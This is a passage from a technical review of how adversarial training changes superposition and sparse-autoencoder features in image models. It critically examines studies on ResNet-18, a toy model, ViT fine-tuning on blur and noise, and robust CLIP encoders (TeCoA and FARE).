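| None | – | 1.642 | 1.1528 | 3.815 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.655 | 1.1315 | 3.689 |
| 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.556 | 1.1277 | 3.695 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.495 | 1.1242 | 3.681 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.494 | 1.1432 | 3.782 |
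| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.413 | 1.1301 | 3.732 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.362 | 1.1260 | 3.716 |

All six robust models have a lower SAE error than the ordinary one, so the ResNet18 result isn't specific to images. But their activations also vary in slightly fewer directions, which could also explain the lower error. Across the seven models, the SAE error has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the participation ratio and only 0.50 with the rise in loss under attack, though with so few models that difference could be chance. A second measure of how quickly the variance falls off, calculated without the five largest directions, puts the models in the same order as robustness does, so it matches the error no better than robustness.

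Elimadi uses these measures to argue that the simpler representation is real and not a product of the SAE. That seems right, but "simpler" covers both fewer features and lower rank. To test whether lower rank is enough to explain the result for ResNet18, one could train SAEs on random activations with the same covariance as each network's. It would be enough if the error still fell as the networks became more robust.

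Gorton and Lewis also argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if others can explain it differently afterwards. The result is less surprising, though, because *Feature Purification* had already linked adversarial training to cleaner features in 2020, without using superposition to explain the link.

### Some robust networks have more features

Bereska and colleagues tried to count the features directly. They ran a ReLU SAE over many images, computed each dictionary feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and converted the shares into an effective number:

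$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Like the participation ratio, $F$ equals the number of features when all have equal shares and is much lower when a few dominate. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced $F$ by up to 50% in the early layers, left it about the same in the middle layers, and increased it up to fourfold in the late layers. Making the network a quarter as wide eliminated the late increase and weakened the early reduction. On simpler images, small networks and ten-class tasks tended to lose features, while large networks and two-class tasks tended to gain them. The paper concludes that a network with spare capacity resists attacks by adding features, while one without it has to prune them.

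This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found a different pattern. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the same architecture may have little spare capacity there, but Bereska and colleagues didn't test ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

The two results may not conflict. $F$ counts the features used across a whole set of images, while a TopK SAE's error depends heavily on how many features are active in each image. Suppose an ordinary network has 400 features, each active on 10% of images, and a robust one has 1,000, each active on 1%. The robust network has a higher $F$, but an average image activates only 10 of its features, compared with 40 in the ordinary network, so a TopK SAE would probably fit the robust network better.

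The fourfold increase may also come partly from the SAE. The team doesn't report standardising the activations, so if adversarial training makes late-layer activations larger, $F$ could rise for that reason alone. Doubling every activation quadruples the reconstruction term in a ReLU SAE's loss but only doubles the sparsity penalty, so the SAE behaves as if $\lambda$ had been halved. In a separate test, the team found that $F$ keeps growing with dictionary size when the penalty is weak.

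The fall in the number of features in the early layers fits the idea that adversarial training removes non-robust features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that faint perturbations can easily exploit the low-level statistics these layers process, so the layers would have to lose some features. They measured how many features the layers lost, but not whether those features were non-robust.

### Planting the non-robust features

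In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi avoids this difficulty by deciding in advance which features are non-robust. He proposes that adversarial training makes a model abandon non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent and therefore less superposition. He tested this in Gorton and Lewis's toy model, which rebuilds 100 input features from 20 hidden values:

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

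Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. A feature counts as dropped if its column is shorter than 0.01. Superposition is measured as the sum of the squared entries of $W$ divided by 20.

In the first experiment, all 100 features had the same distribution. Adversarial training reduced superposition and made the model drop more features at each of the four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the effect appears there. With or without adversarial training, the model drops most features at 0.70 and below and keeps them all at 0.98 and above.

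Elimadi attributes the extra dropped features to a difference between robust and non-robust ones. This result is a problem for that explanation, because no feature in this experiment was more robust than another. Adversarial training must therefore be able to reduce superposition for some other reason, such as the harm interference does when an attacker can exploit it.

In the second experiment, he multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to represent robust features, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level. The ordinary model dropped none at sparsity levels of 0.88 and 0.90, so the toy model had room for all 100 features there, and adversarial training removed the 70.

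The match is perfect, but it is hard to see how this set-up could have produced any other result. At a sparsity of 0.90, the attack budget was about 0.95, or 10% of the average length of an input. Small features never exceed 0.2, so the budget was several times what an attacker needed to fake or erase one. It was also nearly twice the combined length of all the small features active on a typical input. Large features reach 6.0, so the same budget could alter them only slightly. Testing a ratio smaller than 30 to 1 between the maximum sizes of large and small features would show whether the model separates the two groups when the choice is less obvious.

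Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfere more with the others, and argues that this makes them harmful to keep. The measurement supports that argument only weakly. He rescales every direction to length one before measuring interference, which magnifies a dropped feature's direction at least a hundredfold. At its real length, it barely interferes with anything. (His printed formula also gives a 20-by-20 table comparing hidden units, rather than the 100-by-100 table needed to compare features.) He also measures interference in the finished model, after the features are gone, so it may be a result of their removal rather than the cause.

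The larger difference is between these planted features and the non-robust features in photographs. The toy model has no class labels, so its features can't predict a label on clean data and then fail under attack. The experiment instead treats low-amplitude features as the non-robust ones. In a deep network, a pattern that is faint in the pixels may produce a strong activation several layers later, so non-robust dictionary features aren't necessarily weak. Elimadi calls his set-up an approximation and names SAEs on real models as the next step.

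That step requires matching features between models. SAEs trained separately on an ordinary network and a robust one number their entries differently and may divide the same concept differently, so an entry with no counterpart isn't necessarily a feature that robust training removed. Bereska and colleagues suggest training a joint SAE on both networks, which could show whether the robust network replaces vulnerable features or adds new versions of them.

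### Training on blur and noise

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found almost no change in the sparse codes after training for robustness, but the study didn't involve attacks. It uses "adversarial" to mean training on common corruptions, which weren't optimised to fool the model. The researchers fine-tuned ViT-B/16 classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at three levels of severity.

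Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the type of corruption used in training. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on blur did little to improve accuracy on noisy pictures, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

The team then trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer's outputs for a mixture of clean and corrupted pictures, with 32 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions. For each patch, they computed the cosine similarity between its codes in the original picture and the blurred version. For both ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, the distribution of similarities was nearly the same in the original model and the one tuned on the strongest blur. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gain in robustness may not depend on fundamental changes in what the model represents.

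But the model did change, because accuracy on blurred pictures rose by ten points. The tuned models also reached the correct class in an earlier layer. The similarity scores may have missed the relevant change because they compare patch tokens, whereas the classifier uses the CLS token.

Cosine similarity is also insensitive to weak features. Suppose a code has 10 entries at 5.0 and 100 entries at 0.1. Setting all 100 weak entries to zero gives a code whose similarity to the original is still 0.998. If training stopped a corruption from disturbing many weak features, the scores would therefore barely change. Each score also compares two codes from the same model, so a model could replace many of its features and keep the same distribution of scores.

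Even with a perfect measure, this comparison would provide little evidence about non-robust features. Blur removes fine detail, whereas an attack adds detail chosen to mislead the model. Random noise also adds detail, but its effects on a class score mostly cancel, so a model can learn to tolerate noise and still rely on patterns that an attacker could reverse. The non-robust feature account therefore doesn't predict that training on blur or noise would remove those patterns. Repeating the comparison with PGD images instead of corrupted ones would be a relevant test.

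### Robust versions of CLIP

Researchers have also made CLIP's image encoder robust, mainly with two methods, TeCoA and FARE. Nobody seems to have published an SAE for either kind of encoder. The methods differ in ways that would affect what a dictionary could show.

TeCoA trains with labels. As *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) sets out, it keeps the text encoder fixed and adjusts the image encoder's parameters $\omega$ so that attacked images still match the correct caption:

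$$\min_\omega \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_\omega(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i)$$

FARE uses no labels or captions. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), it keeps the vector of an attacked image close to the vector that the original CLIP gave the clean image:

$$\min_\omega \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| I_\omega(x_i + \delta_i) - I_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_i) \right\|_2^2$$

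*Robust CLIP* (2024) reports that TeCoA does better on ImageNet, the dataset it trains on. FARE is more accurate on clean images from other datasets, where it nearly matches the original CLIP, and its robustness there is similar to TeCoA's or slightly lower. So a feature missing from a TeCoA encoder's dictionary might have been non-robust, or it might have been unnecessary for telling the ImageNet classes apart. The natural control would be a CLIP model fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images with the same captions.

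FARE trains a new encoder to match the original CLIP vector, so on clean images the encoder has to reproduce whatever non-robust patterns contributed to that vector, without letting an attack change that contribution. It might do so by computing the same dictionary feature from evidence that is harder to attack, for example by recognising a gibbon from its outline when the original relied on faint detail in the fur. The final-layer dictionary could then look almost unchanged on clean images, even though its features had become robust.

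If FARE's final vectors stay close enough to the original CLIP's, a dictionary trained on the original's image vectors should work for both encoders, and there would be no need to match entries between two SAEs. One could give both encoders the same panda image, attack each within the same perturbation limit, and compare how far the "gibbon" feature rises. The earlier layers would still need new dictionaries, because FARE doesn't require their activations to stay the same.

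The only relevant measurement so far is of the whole image vector. When Xing and colleagues repeated their noise test on clean images with adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders, the vectors moved much less than the original encoder's. The fine-tuned encoders' dictionary features should therefore also change less under noise, at least near the output. But we can't tell from this measurement whether these encoders have lost their fragile features or respond less to everything.
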